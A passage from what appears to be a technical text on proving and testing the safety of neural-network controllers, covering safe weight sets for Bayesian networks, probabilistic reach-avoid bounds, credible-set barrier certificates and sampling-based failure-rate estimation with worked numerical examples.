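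The limit on disagreement comes from *conformal prediction*, which sets a threshold from the scores of earlier examples. Kim and colleagues computed the largest disagreement along each of 200,000 familiar trajectories and set the limit so that a new familiar trajectory passes with at least 95 percent probability. This bounds the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed alarms, since four networks can agree on a wrong prediction in an unfamiliar situation.

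If no candidate passes, the program gradually lowers α, and Kim and colleagues state that this fallback has no safety guarantee. A handover is only as safe as whatever takes over, and it must happen while recovery is still possible. In the running example with an actuator limit of 0.2, suppose the Bayesian controller hands over to the fixed controller with w = 0.7 whenever the standard deviation of its action exceeds 0.1, which happens when |x| is above 0.4. The Bayesian controller's worst possible action before the handover moves the state from 0.4 to 0.68, and from there the fixed controller always brings the machine back. This arrangement is surely safe, but the proof uses only the actuator limit and the fixed controller's region of attraction, so it would hold even if the uncertainty estimate were badly calibrated, as long as the handover came no later than |x| = 0.4.

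## Proving safety when the weights are uncertain

The fallback controller made the handover at the end of the last section safe, whatever the Bayesian network did beforehand. Proving the Bayesian controller itself safe is harder, because normally distributed weights give some probability to every action. Lechner and colleagues were the first to solve this problem for an infinite horizon. They limit the weights, then prove that every controller whose weights stay within the limits is safe.

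### The safe weight set

A set of weight combinations is a *safe weight set* if no trajectory ever reaches an unsafe state as long as the controller takes its weights from the set. One candidate is the set of all combinations in which each weight lies within a chosen distance ε of its posterior mean. The controller may draw new weights at every step, so the proof has to cover every possible sequence of draws.

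In the running example, the weight w has a posterior mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation σ of 0.25, and the next state is (1.2 − w)x(t). The deviation cannot grow if 1.2 − w lies between −1 and 1, so every w from 0.2 to 2.2 is safe. For any sequence of such weights, the interval |x| ≤ 0.6 is an inductive invariant. If the controller keeps drawing the same weight from outside the range 0.2 to 2.2, the deviation grows without limit. The largest safe ε is therefore 0.5, the distance from 0.7 down to 0.2. Weights within 0.5 of the mean are within two standard deviations, so they make up 95.4 percent of the posterior.

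At w = 0.2 the factor 1.2 − w is 1, so the state never shrinks. A controller that drew 0.2 every time would hold the deviation at 0.6 forever, so the system would be safe but not stable. A proof that required a strictly decreasing Lyapunov function would have to exclude this weight.

The symmetric interval also leaves out the safe weights between 1.2 and 2.2. The full safe range, from 0.2 to 2.2, contains 97.7 percent of the posterior probability.

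The invariant has to hold for every weight in the set at every step, so the proof also covers a controller that draws its weights once and keeps them throughout the run. Drawing once and redrawing at every step can lead to very different failure probabilities, but a proof of sure safety involves no probabilities. For fixed weights, however, the condition can be stricter than necessary. Suppose w is 1.7 and the controller adds an uncertain offset b between −0.7 and 0.7, so that x(t+1) = −0.5x(t) + b. With any fixed b, the deviation never exceeds 1.0. If b can change between steps, a state of −0.6 can go to 1.0 with b = 0.7 and then to −1.2 with b = −0.7, which is unsafe. No invariant therefore exists for this set of offsets, although the controller is safe with each fixed offset.

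### Constraints that cover every weight at once

A solver checks a proposed invariant by searching for a counterexample, which now includes the weights as well as the state. This is difficult because a network multiplies its weights by its neurons' values, and both are unknown. Mixed-integer linear programming, the fastest method Lechner and colleagues considered, cannot handle products of unknowns.

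The method replaces each product of an uncertain weight and a neuron's output with bounds. The output z of a ReLU is never negative, so if the next weight lies between m − ε and m + ε, its product with z lies between (m − ε)z and (m + ε)z. Both bounds are linear in z because m and ε are known numbers. Adding up the bounds across a layer, including the bias, gives a lower and an upper limit on the input to each neuron in the next layer. The solver may assign that input any value between these limits.

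The first layer needs an extra step because a state variable can be negative, in which case the largest weight gives the lower bound on the product wx instead of the upper bound. In the running example with ε = 0.5, wx lies between 0.1 and 0.6 for x = 0.5, but between −0.6 and −0.1 for x = −0.5. The encoding therefore splits each state variable into a positive and a negative part, which takes additional ReLUs.

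For each ReLU, a variable a records whether the neuron is off (0) or on (1), as in the mixed-integer programs for Lyapunov functions. This encoding requires finite limits on every neuron's value, which exist if the states and ε are bounded. If the dynamics are also piecewise linear, the whole search is a mixed-integer linear program. For other dynamics, the engineer can treat a as a real number, add the equation a(a − 1) = 0 to restrict it to 0 or 1, and use a slower solver such as dReal.

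Unlike most of the bounds in earlier sections, this encoding allows only actions that the network can produce with weights in the set. As the weights vary continuously across their intervals, a neuron's input takes every value between its two limits. No other neuron uses the same weights, so weights can be chosen independently for each neuron. The constraints for a network therefore have a solution exactly when some combination of weights in the set produces an unsafe output.

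That argument fails for convolutional networks, which apply the same weight at many places in an image. The constraints would let one weight take a different value at each place. A proof of safety would still be sound, but a counterexample might not correspond to any possible network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies shared weights because a memory fault in a stored weight affects every place the network uses it. It proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is safe for every combination of weights in a box is as hard as deciding whether a formula made of polynomials holds for all real numbers. Complexity theorists generally believe this is harder than mixed-integer linear programming.

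### Learning an invariant

A second network g, with fixed weights, describes the proposed invariant as the set of states where g(x) ≥ 0. Its training data begin with sampled starting states, labelled as inside, and sampled unsafe states, labelled as outside. The solver then makes three checks:

1. No state inside the set has a next state outside it, for any weights in the weight set.
2. Every starting state is inside.
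3. Every unsafe state is outside.

If all three succeed, the weight set is safe. Otherwise the algorithm retrains g on the counterexample, as in the search for Lyapunov functions.

For a counterexample to the second or third check, the correct label is known. A counterexample to the first is a pair of states, x labelled inside and x′ labelled outside, and either label could be wrong. The training penalty for such a pair is therefore a product of two factors. One becomes small if g changes to put x outside, the other if g changes to put x′ inside, and either change is enough to reduce the penalty.

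The algorithm can also start with more data, by simulating trajectories from random states and labelling each state by whether its trajectory reached an unsafe state. A wrong label can slow the training but cannot make a proof unsound.

If the algorithm runs out of time, it prints "unsafe". This is misleading, because failing to find an invariant does not prove that an unsafe trajectory exists. Lechner and colleagues name refutation as an open problem.

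The search for a large weight set begins with a small ε and raises it until a proof fails or time runs out. Each attempt starts from the previous invariant and its counterexamples, which is much faster than starting from scratch.

### Results on three systems

The controllers had one hidden layer of 16 neurons, and all three test systems had dynamics made of linear pieces. The first was an unstable linear system with two state variables and the same limits as the running example: both variables start within 0.6 of zero, and reaching 1.2 is unsafe. The second was a pendulum that starts within 30 degrees of upright and must tilt less than 0.9 radians (about 52 degrees). In the third, an intruder approaches by one unit per step, and the controller moves up, moves down or stays put to avoid it.

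For each system, Lechner and colleagues trained one controller with fixed weights in the first layer and one with random weights throughout. The table gives the largest ε for which they could prove safety, as a multiple of the weights' standard deviation σ, and the run time.

| System | Random layers | No retraining | Retraining | Retraining and simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | All but the first | None (3 s) | 1.5σ (569 s) | 2σ (760 s) |
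| Linear system | All | 0.2σ (3 s) | 0.5σ (6 s) | 0.5σ (96 s) |
| Pendulum | All but the first | None (2 s) | 2σ (220 s) | 2σ (40 s) |
| Pendulum | All | None (2 s) | 0.2σ (1,729 s) | 1.5σ (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance | All but the first | None (2 s) | None | 2σ (154 s) |
| Collision avoidance | All | None (2 s) | None | 1.5σ (225 s) |

Without retraining on counterexamples, only one of the six attempts produced a proof, and it covered a very small set. The simulated labels helped almost as much. Collision avoidance could not be proved without them, and on the pendulum they gave a set at least as large in less time.

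With retraining and simulated labels, the largest multiple of σ for which the solver could prove safety was smaller on all three systems when the first layer also had random weights. But the two kinds of controller had different priors, so equal multiples do not necessarily mean equally wide intervals. The researchers tried only certain values of ε, so the true limit may be somewhat higher than the table shows.

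The paper's appendix places the collisions at the intruder's starting distance, which would make some starting states unsafe. This must be a misprint, because no invariant could then contain every starting state and exclude every unsafe one.

### Drawing weights from the set

A proof about the weight set is useful only if the controller never uses weights outside that set. Lechner and colleagues propose *rejection sampling*, which draws all the weights and discards the draw if any weight is outside its interval. In the running example, it would discard about one draw in 22.

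With more weights this quickly becomes impractical. If the weights are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all n of them lie within two standard deviations is 0.9545ⁿ. That is about 1 percent for 100 weights and about 6 in 10²¹ for 1,000. At a billion draws per second, a controller with 1,000 weights would take about 5,000 years on average to produce an action.

This problem affects even the small test controllers. Those for the linear system and the pendulum each have 65 weights and biases, of which 17 are random if the first layer is fixed. With 17 random values and a limit of 2σ, the program would accept 45 percent of draws. With all 65 random, it would accept one draw in 11,000 at the pendulum's limit of 1.5σ, and about one in 10²⁷ at the linear system's limit of 0.5σ.

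The solution is to redraw only the weights that fall outside their intervals. If the weights are independent, this gives the same distribution as rejecting whole draws, and it takes an average of 1.05 draws per weight for intervals of ±2σ and 2.6 for ±0.5σ. If the weights are correlated in the posterior, redrawing them one by one ignores the correlations. The controller is still safe, because every combination of weights in the set is safe, but its actions no longer follow the posterior.

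### What the truncated distribution still says

Truncation at 2σ changes the controller's behaviour surprisingly little. It reduces each weight's standard deviation by 12 percent, from 0.25 to 0.22 in the running example. If an action is a sum of contributions from many independent weights, its standard deviation also falls by 12 percent. This holds even with 100 weights, when the set contains only 1 percent of the posterior, because a typical draw has four or five weights slightly outside their limits and moving them back inside hardly affects the sum.

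At 0.5σ, however, truncation removes 72 percent of the standard deviation, and the remaining distribution is almost flat between its limits. Its width then depends mainly on the ε that the solver could prove safe, and hardly on the data. An engineer could mistake a narrow spread of actions for confidence when it only reflects a difficult proof. The program should therefore draw its actions from the truncated distribution but compute its warnings from the original posterior.

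More data can make truncation less important. In the running example, with 12 demonstrations instead of three and the same average correction, the posterior mean would be 0.63 and the standard deviation 0.14. The largest safe ε would be 0.43, or 3.1 standard deviations, and the set would keep 99.8 percent of the posterior.

An engineer who only wants safe actions could fix every weight at its mean, which the same proof covers. Random weights are more useful during training, when a controller has to try different actions to improve. Lechner and colleagues sketch an algorithm for this but do not test it. The controller collects experience with weights from the safe set, and training then adjusts the means while keeping them inside the set. The original proof therefore covers the new mean controller but not random draws around the new means, so the algorithm has to find a new ε after every update.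 If each proof took between 40 and 877 seconds, as on the pendulum, a thousand updates would take between 11 hours and ten days.

### Progress since 2021

*Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, still uses this method to explain what a safe weight set is. Later researchers have made progress on several problems the method left open, but mostly for single network outputs outside a feedback loop or for controllers with fixed weights.

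*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) addresses one of these problems, refutation, by looking for boxes of weights that are certainly unsafe. This is easier than proving safety, because it takes only one input that gives an unsafe output for every weight in the box, and a gradient attack can find one. Subtracting the posterior probability of the unsafe boxes from one gives an upper bound on the probability that the network is safe. In the running example, with w drawn once per run, the same idea would show that every weight below 0.2 is unsafe from the single starting state 0.6. These weights have a probability of 2.3 percent, so the probability of safety is at most 97.7 percent.

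The shape of the weight set has also become more flexible. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) uses the network's gradient to extend a box further in the directions that affect the output least. For example, a weight that feeds a switched-off ReLU can change without affecting the output until the change is large enough to switch the neuron on.

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that a controller with fixed weights stays safe forever under random disturbances. The lower bound uses a supermartingale, and the upper bound uses a function that rises on average.

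Solvers for fixed-weight controllers have also improved, and many of the recent methods that Li and colleagues list propagate bounds instead of solving mixed-integer programs. In principle, a bound-propagation method could treat the uncertain weights as additional inputs. But it would then have to bound a product for every random weight, and linear bounds on products are among the loosest.

### Working backwards through a Bayesian model of the machine

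If the uncertain weights belong to a model of the machine, truncation does not help, so the best available result is a probability. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches a goal within N steps while avoiding all unsafe states. Wicker and colleagues extended the method in 2023.

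Let V(x, t) be the probability of success from state x at time t. It is 1 in the goal and 0 in the unsafe states. At the horizon it is 0 everywhere outside the goal, and at earlier times

V(x, t) = the average of V(x′, t+1) over all possible next states x′

This average runs over the whole posterior and has no formula. The method therefore divides the state space into cells and computes, for each cell, a number that is no higher than V at any state in it. For each cell and time step, the program does the following:

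1. It draws weights from the posterior and widens them into a small box.
2. It computes bounds on the next state for every state in the cell, every weight in the box and all but the most extreme noise.
3. It keeps the box if every cell that the next state might enter already has a bound of at least v, a chosen threshold.

The new bound is v times the total posterior probability of the boxes kept, reduced slightly to account for the extreme noise. The program can also use several thresholds and add up the results.

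Suppose the controller in the running example is fixed at w = 0.7, and the machine's growth factor a has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The goal is |x| ≤ 0.2. Every state in the cell with |x| between 0.2 and 0.4 reaches the goal in one step if |a − 0.7| ≤ 0.5, which has a probability of 0.50. With two steps left, the state may also miss the goal on the first step but stay within 0.4 of zero, which has a probability of 0.48, and then reach the goal on the second step with a probability of at least 0.50. The two-step bound is therefore 0.50 + 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.74. The true probability is about 0.90 even from x = 0.4, the worst state in the cell. The bound is lower because after each step it assumes the worst state in the next cell.

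These figures hold if the machine's behaviour changes at random at every step, as Wicker and colleagues assume. With a second cell from 0.4 to 0.6 and a long horizon, the bound for the first cell rises above 0.998. But if a is fixed, the machine can reach the goal from the first cell only when a is below 1.7. The probability of that is 0.977, so the calculated bound is too high to be a valid lower bound for such a machine.

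The bounds also depend strongly on how the controller was trained. In the 2021 experiments, a puck sliding on a plane reached its goal in 74 percent of simulated runs, and the proved bound was 0.44. After Wicker and colleagues retrained the controller to raise the bound, the puck reached its goal in 99 percent of runs, and the bound was 0.96. For a hovercraft that always reached the goal in simulation, retraining raised the bound from 0.67 to 0.97. The team also tested a simulated car with 25 state variables, but only for one step.

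The 2023 experiments used a point mass with four state variables and a horizon of 50 steps. To improve the controllers, the program tried 100 actions in each cell and kept the one with the highest bound.

| Obstacles | Controller | Success in simulation | Average proved bound | Share of states with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Learned | 79% | 0.21 | 64% |
| One obstacle | Improved | 94% | 0.79 | 81% |
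| Three obstacles | Learned | 81% | 0.19 | 48% |
| Three obstacles | Improved | 94% | 0.60 | 62% |
| Zigzag of five triangles | Learned | 82% | 0.19 | 19% |
| Zigzag of five triangles | Improved | 100% | 0.71 | 91% |

An average can hide large differences between states. In the zigzag, the learned controller had no guarantee for four fifths of the states, but its average bound over the rest was 0.98.

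Computing the bounds took six hours on 90 processor cores, and improving a controller took eight hours. The number of cells grows too quickly for the method to handle systems with many state variables, as with Hamilton-Jacobi grids. Deeper models also gave looser bounds, averaging 0.81 with one hidden layer and 0.62 with three. Drawing more weight boxes raised the three-layer average to 0.87 but took one and a half times as long.

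One way to avoid the cells is to look for a function that lies below V everywhere, as *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) does for systems with random disturbances. The function can change between time steps, and the method covers both finite and infinite horizons.

### Proofs over a credible set of models

If the machine follows one fixed but unknown law, it is more suitable to prove safety over a *credible set*, a set of models that contains the true one with a posterior probability of at least 1 − η. Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, prove that if one controller satisfies the barrier condition for every model in the set, the machine stays safe forever with at least that probability. The guarantee does not weaken over time, because the only uncertainty is which model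 is true.

In the running example with w fixed at 0.7, the values of a between 0.7 and 1.7 form a 95.4 percent credible set. For all of them, the factor a − 0.7 lies between 0 and 1, so the set |x| ≤ 0.6 is invariant. The arithmetic is the same as for the safe weight set, but the program cannot discard the remaining 4.6 percent. The engineer can reduce the risk by choosing a better controller. With w = 1.2, the machine is safe for every a between 0.2 and 2.2, four standard deviations on either side of the mean, and the probability of safety rises to 99.994 percent.

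Leung and Paré apply this to physical systems whose structure is known but whose stored energy has to be learned from data. They learn it with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, but the proof would accept a Bayesian neural network if its credible sets were valid. Uncertainty enters in two places. The barrier function B itself contains the unknown energy, so they use the lowest value of B that the credible set allows. The machine's motion is also uncertain, so their safety filter permits an action u only if

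∇B(x)·(μ(x) + b(x)u) + αB(x) ≥ λ‖Σ(x)^½∇B(x)‖

Here μ(x) is the predicted motion without control, b(x) is the known effect of the action, and Σ(x) is the covariance of the prediction. The right side is a safety margin that grows where the prediction is more uncertain, and λ sets how conservative the filter is. If each of the two uncertain quantities has a 5 percent chance of falling outside its credible set, the total risk is at most 10 percent.

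The proof assumes that the credible bounds hold at all states at once, which is a stronger requirement than holding with 95 percent probability at each state separately. It also assumes that the filter can always find a permitted action.

The filter was tested on a mass-spring system and trained repeatedly on 20 measurements, with new noise each time. Violations became more frequent as the permitted risk increased and rarer with more data. But the observed and predicted violation rates differed most when the permitted risk was low, which is what engineers usually want.

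*Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) tests a barrier function on models drawn from the posterior. Each model must satisfy the barrier condition, which covers all future times, so only the models are sampled. If every model in a large enough test set passes, the barrier function is valid for the real system with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound holds with confidence at least 1 − β, because the test set may be unrepresentative. The guarantee depends on treating the real system as another draw from the same posterior.

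### A posterior probability is not a failure frequency

The three kinds of proof answer different questions.

| Question | Proof | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Is every run of this random controller safe? | Safe weight set | Known dynamics, and a program that never uses weights outside the set |
| How likely is the system to reach its goal in time and avoid danger? | Backward recursion | A correct posterior, and behaviour that varies independently from step to step |
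| How sure can we be that this machine will always stay safe? | Credible set of models | A correct posterior, and one fixed law for the machine |

A credible-set guarantee of 95.4 percent describes our uncertainty about the machine, not how often its runs will succeed. In the running example with w = 0.7, the machine has one value of a. If that value is 1.7 or less, no run ever fails, and if it is higher, every run that starts away from zero eventually fails. By contrast, the unreliable actuator in the section on certificates fails at random in one step out of ten, and an engineer could measure that frequency by running the machine.

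The posterior probability also depends on the engineer's prior beliefs. Suppose the posterior for a came from a prior with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, combined with measurements that also averaged 1.2 and had three times the prior's precision. The probability that a is at most 1.7 is then 97.7 percent. An engineer who had expected a to be about 2, with the same standard deviation, would get a posterior mean of 1.4 from the same measurements. The probability of safety for the same machine and controller would be only 88.5 percent.

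## What sampled test runs can and cannot establish

The credible-set guarantees in the last section depend on the engineer's prior beliefs, but test runs can support a claim that doesn't. The engineer runs the system many times under randomly drawn conditions and counts the failures. The claim is about the probability of failure in runs of the same length, with conditions drawn in the same way, so it is weaker than a guarantee that the system never fails.

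### How many clean runs support a claim

Suppose each run fails with the same unknown probability, independently of the others. If that probability were p or higher, the chance of n runs without a failure would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, the engineer can therefore claim with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below p, provided that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below a small value p, with confidence 1 − δ, takes about ln(1/δ)/p independent runs without a failure. At 95 percent confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so about 3,000 such runs support a failure rate below 0.1 percent, and about 3 billion support a rate below one in a billion. Raising the confidence to 99 percent multiplies these numbers by only about 1.5.

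The confidence level describes the test procedure, which a controller with a failure rate of p or higher would pass at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular controller has a 95 percent chance of having a failure rate below p. Calculating that chance would again require a prior.

A failure during the test does not end it, but the engineer then needs more runs. Supporting a failure rate below 0.1 percent takes about 4,700 runs with one failure and about 6,300 with two. The engineer has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because adding more after each failure gives a bad controller several chances to pass.

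### Rare failures and slow ones

Earlier methods sample a Bayesian network's weights to estimate how likely the network is to be safe. Lechner and colleagues object that a 99.9 percent chance of safety is too low for millions of vehicles and that every run is finite, two points raised in the first section.

An engineer can address the objection about 99.9 percent by doing more runs. To expect less than one failure among a million vehicles, the engineer must show that the failure rate is below one in a million, which takes three million runs without a failure. That is feasible for a small controller in simulation, but hardly for a physical machine. The objection about time remains however many runs the engineer does.

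The running example shows both problems. Suppose every run starts at |x| = 0.6. When the Bayesian controller draws w once per run, the 2.3 percent of runs with w below 0.2 eventually become unsafe. Even if each run could continue forever, a set of 100 runs would include no failures about one time in ten.

If the tests stop after ten steps, they miss about half of the failures. The deviation has to double in ten steps to reach 1.2, so the factor 1.2 − w must be at least 1.072. That means w must be at most 0.128, which has a probability of 1.1 percent. With w = 0.19, the deviation grows by one percent per step and crosses the limit after 70 steps. Tests of 100 steps would find failures in 2.1 percent of runs.

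If a controller fails in 1.1 percent of ten-step runs, there is about a one in nine chance that 200 such runs will show no failures. An engineer who saw that result could claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1.5 percent. The claim would be true for ten-step runs but not for a machine that runs all day. More ten-step runs would only bring the estimate closer to 1.1 percent.

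As with reachable sets, a certificate can extend a run's result to all later times if the run ends inside a set the engineer has proved invariant for the controller in use.

### Different conditions and reused tests

A test result also depends on how the engineer chooses the test conditions. The faulty controller from the first section misbehaves only between 0.59 and 0.60, so it fails in one run out of 120 if the starting states are spread evenly. But it fails every time if the machine in use always starts at 0.595.

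If engineers know how conditions in use differ from those in the tests, they can adjust the bound on the failure rate. When no condition is more than M times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most M times the rate in the tests. For example, if a car drives on ice in 1 percent of its tests but 20 percent of its trips, and no other condition differs by more, then M is 20, and a bound of 0.1 percent from the tests becomes 2 percent in use. If the tests include no ice, they give no bound for icy roads.

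Tests also lose their value when the engineer uses them to improve the controller. Suppose 20 candidate controllers each fail in exactly 1 percent of runs. A controller passes if it completes 299 runs without a failure, which is enough to support a failure rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Each candidate has about a 5 percent chance of passing, but if each gets its own 299 runs, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. An engineer who reports only that one would falsely claim that its failure rate is below 1 percent.

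If the list of candidates was fixed before the test, the engineer can divide δ by the number of candidates. For 20 candidates, this doubles the number of runs to 597, and all the candidates can share the same runs. This correction does not work if the engineer retrains a network on failures found in the tests. The final weights then depend on the test runs, and no short list can cover all the weights that could result. The new controller therefore needs to be tested on runs that were not used in its training.

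### Looking where failures are likely

Plain sampling spends most of its runs on harmless conditions. *Importance sampling* draws the conditions z from another distribution, with density q, under which failures are common. If φ is the true density, the estimate of the failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) × the sum of φ(zᵢ)/q(zᵢ) over all runs i that fail

A condition that is ten times as common under q as in reality counts for only a tenth.

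In the running example, we could draw w from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 instead of 0.7. Half of the runs would then fail, if they were long enough, and a failure at w = 0.2 would count as 0.135 of a failure. The estimate would still average 2.3 percent, but with an eighteenth of the variance, so 100 runs would be as informative as 1,800 plain ones. Importance sampling helps more when failures are rarer. If the standard deviation of w were 0.1, only three runs in ten million would fail, and plain sampling would need about 600,000 times as many runs as importance sampling.

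The engineer has to know φ and have a good idea of where the failures are. Suppose strong corrections also damaged the machine, so that it failed for w above 1.2 as well as below 0.2. The true failure rate would be 4.6 percent. But a thousand draws around 0.2 would have a 97 percent chance of containing no weight above 1.2, so the estimate would stay near 2.3 percent, with no sign of an error. Long runs with random disturbances are also difficult, because the correction for a run of 100 steps is a product of 100 ratios, and a few runs with very large products can dominate the estimate.

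*Subset simulation* estimates the probability of a rare failure without requiring the engineer to know where the failures are. It treats the failure as the last in a series of increasingly rare events and multiplies the probabilities of each event given the one before. The program might run 1,000 simulations and keep the 100 that came closest to failing. It then makes small random changes to their conditions, accepting changes by a rule that preserves the original distribution, until it has 1,000 runs that all came at least that close. Then it repeats the selection. If each round keeps one tenth of the runs, about six rounds reach a probability of one in a million. Plain sampling would need a hundred million runs to produce a hundred such failures.

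The program needs a score for how close each run came to failing. *Signal temporal logic*, a specification language that Manganaris and colleagues describe in their survey, can provide this score, called the run's robustness. It measures how far the run is from violating the requirement. If the requirement is that |x| stay below 1.2 for ten steps, the robustness is the smallest value of 1.2 − |x(t)| over those steps.

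This score is useless in the running example. Every run that converges has its largest deviation at the start, so it scores 0.6 whether w is 0.3 or 0.7, and the program has no basis for selecting runs. The final deviation is a better score. One tenth of the runs end above 0.083, and about one in nine of those is unsafe, which gives the correct 1.1 percent. Neither score would help with the faulty controller, because a run that starts at 0.589 shows no more sign of failure than any other.

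*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure. A reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances at each step and receives a higher reward when the system fails and when the disturbances are probable. In the version of the running example with an unreliable actuator, the program would have to discover that four actuator failures in a row make the system unsafe. Plain sampling produces this sequence about once in 10,000 runs, but the program has only 16 possible four-step sequences to search.

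The sequence has a probability of 0.01 percent, so the system fails at least that often. This is only a lower bound on the failure probability, and a safety claim needs an upper bound. The program must also be able to control every random choice in the simulator. If it finds no failure, it may have missed one by searching in the wrong places, as a gradient search for counterexamples can.

### Bounds for scores and for tuned designs

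Conformal prediction, used earlier to limit disagreement between networks, can also bound the score of the next run. Suppose the engineer records the largest deviation in each of 999 runs as its score. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The chance that it exceeds all the earlier scores is therefore at most 0.1 percent. For a bound that holds with 95 percent probability, the engineer takes the 950th smallest of the 999 scores.

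The runs must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of their results is equally likely, but they do not have to be independent. A machine that wears out during the tests violates exchangeability.

The 0.1 percent is not directly comparable to the zero-failure bound, which is 0.3 percent for 999 clean runs at 95 percent confidence. The 0.1 percent is a conformal probability, averaged over all the test series the engineer might have recorded, including unlucky ones that make the threshold too low. The zero-failure bound is an upper limit on the failure rate of the controller actually tested, and it can be too low in up to 5 percent of test series.

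*Scenario optimisation* deals with a special case of reused tests. The engineer draws n scenarios at random and chooses the best design that satisfies the requirement in all of them. If the design has d adjustable numbers and the optimisation problem is convex, so that it has no misleading local optima, the probability that the chosen design fails in more than a fraction ε of new scenarios is at most

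the sum of C(n, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to d − 1

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of n. With d = 1, only the term (1 − ε)ⁿ remains, which is the zero-failure bound. To keep ε at 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the engineer needs 299 scenarios for one adjustable number and about 1,600 for ten.

The same scenarios can be used for both design and testing because at most d of them determine the solution to a convex problem with d unknowns. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the formula does not apply to the network's weights. It can apply to a few settings outside the network, such as the size of a safety margin.

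### Estimating a worst case that nobody has sampled

The largest of many samples is usually below the true maximum. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of record floods and similar events, can estimate by how much. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) applies it to Lyapunov functions by sampling individual states instead of whole runs and estimating the highest rate of change of V in the region between two of its levels. If that rate is below zero, V falls everywhere in the region. A separate proof has to cover the small area around the target.

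The program starts many searches at random states. Each search climbs towards higher rates of change, with random noise added so that it also explores. The program divides the results into blocks and keeps only the highest value in each block. It then fits a distribution with three parameters to these block maxima: a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ. If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper end at

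μ − σ/ξ

which is the estimate of the true maximum. To allow for chance, the program repeats the fit on random resamples of the block maxima and takes a high percentile of the results. It accepts the region if this bound is negative and the block maxima fit the distribution reasonably well.

Zanotta and colleagues prove that this distribution is correct if the samples follow the search's long-run distribution and the rate of change has a single, isolated maximum. Finite searches may not meet the first condition, and we generally cannot confirm from the samples that they do. A narrow peak that none of the searches found would not affect the fitted curve. The researchers therefore call the result a "conditional statistical certificate".

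On the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables, an exact sum-of-squares proof covered 95 percent of the true region of attraction. With the same V, the statistical method accepted 83 percent, at a nominal confidence of 99 percent. With a simpler V it accepted 37 percent, so the choice of V mattered more than the method of checking it. The statistical method finds the largest acceptable region by testing one level of V after another, so the chance that at least one level passes wrongly can be higher than 1 percent.

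The method also accepted a system with 500 state variables within ten minutes, at a nominal confidence of 99.99 percent. In the same time, sum-of-squares proofs handled up to 20 variables, and neural Lyapunov functions checked by a solver handled up to ten. But the 500-variable system was linear, and Zanotta and colleagues had constructed it to be stable. A standard matrix calculation can determine in seconds whether a linear system of that size is stable. The experiment shows that the method can handle 500 variables, but it does not test whether its answers are reliable on hard problems.

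The estimated bound is likely to be unreliable when there are many variables. If the rate of change falls off quadratically around its maximum, the theory gives ξ = −2/N for N state variables. With two variables, the upper end lies one σ above μ. With 500 variables, ξ is −0.004 and the upper end lies 250σ above μ. If the fit gave −0.005 instead, the estimate would drop by 50σ. With this many variables, the bound depends on a long extrapolation from samples that are all far below it.

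### When samples become a proof

Finitely many tests can prove a claim about every state in a region if the engineer knows how quickly the outcome can change from one state to another. A function h has *Lipschitz constant* L if its values at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. If every state in the region lies within distance r of some tested state, and h is below −Lr at every tested state, then h is below zero throughout the region.

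In the running example with w = 0.7, states a distance s apart have next states 0.5s apart, so the map from each state to the next has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. Given this constant, a single test showing that x = 0 leads back to 0 proves that every state in |x| ≤ 0.6 moves to within 0.3 of zero. The interval is therefore an inductive invariant and the system is safe forever, which three billion clean runs could not prove without a known Lipschitz constant.

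A less accurate constant requires more tests. If the engineer bounds the two terms of the equation separately, the constant is 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9. Tests at −0.4, 0 and 0.4 are then enough. Every starting state lies within 0.2 of one of them, so its next state is at most 0.2 + 1.9 × 0.2 = 0.58 from zero.

The engineer must prove a bound on the Lipschitz constant, because an estimate from the sampled states can miss a steep stretch between two of them. The faulty controller has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it jumps at 0.59. For a neural network, one can multiply bounds for the layers, but the product is often far above the true value. Testing whole runs makes this worse, because the constant for T steps can be as large as Lᵀ. It is better to test a condition on a single step, such as invariance or the decrease of V.

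The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of state variables. With d variables that each range from −1 to 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 200ᵈ points. That is 40,000 points for two variables, 1.6 billion for four and 64 trillion for six. At a million tests per second, four variables take 27 minutes and six take two years. The quadrotor's twelve would take about 130 trillion years. Branch and bound also has to cover the whole region, but it uses large pieces wherever the bounds allow, so it usually needs far fewer pieces than the grid has points.

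### The evidence from road driving

Nobody has a complete model of city traffic, so the case that driverless cars are safe depends heavily on test evidence. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to driving, with each mile as one run. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

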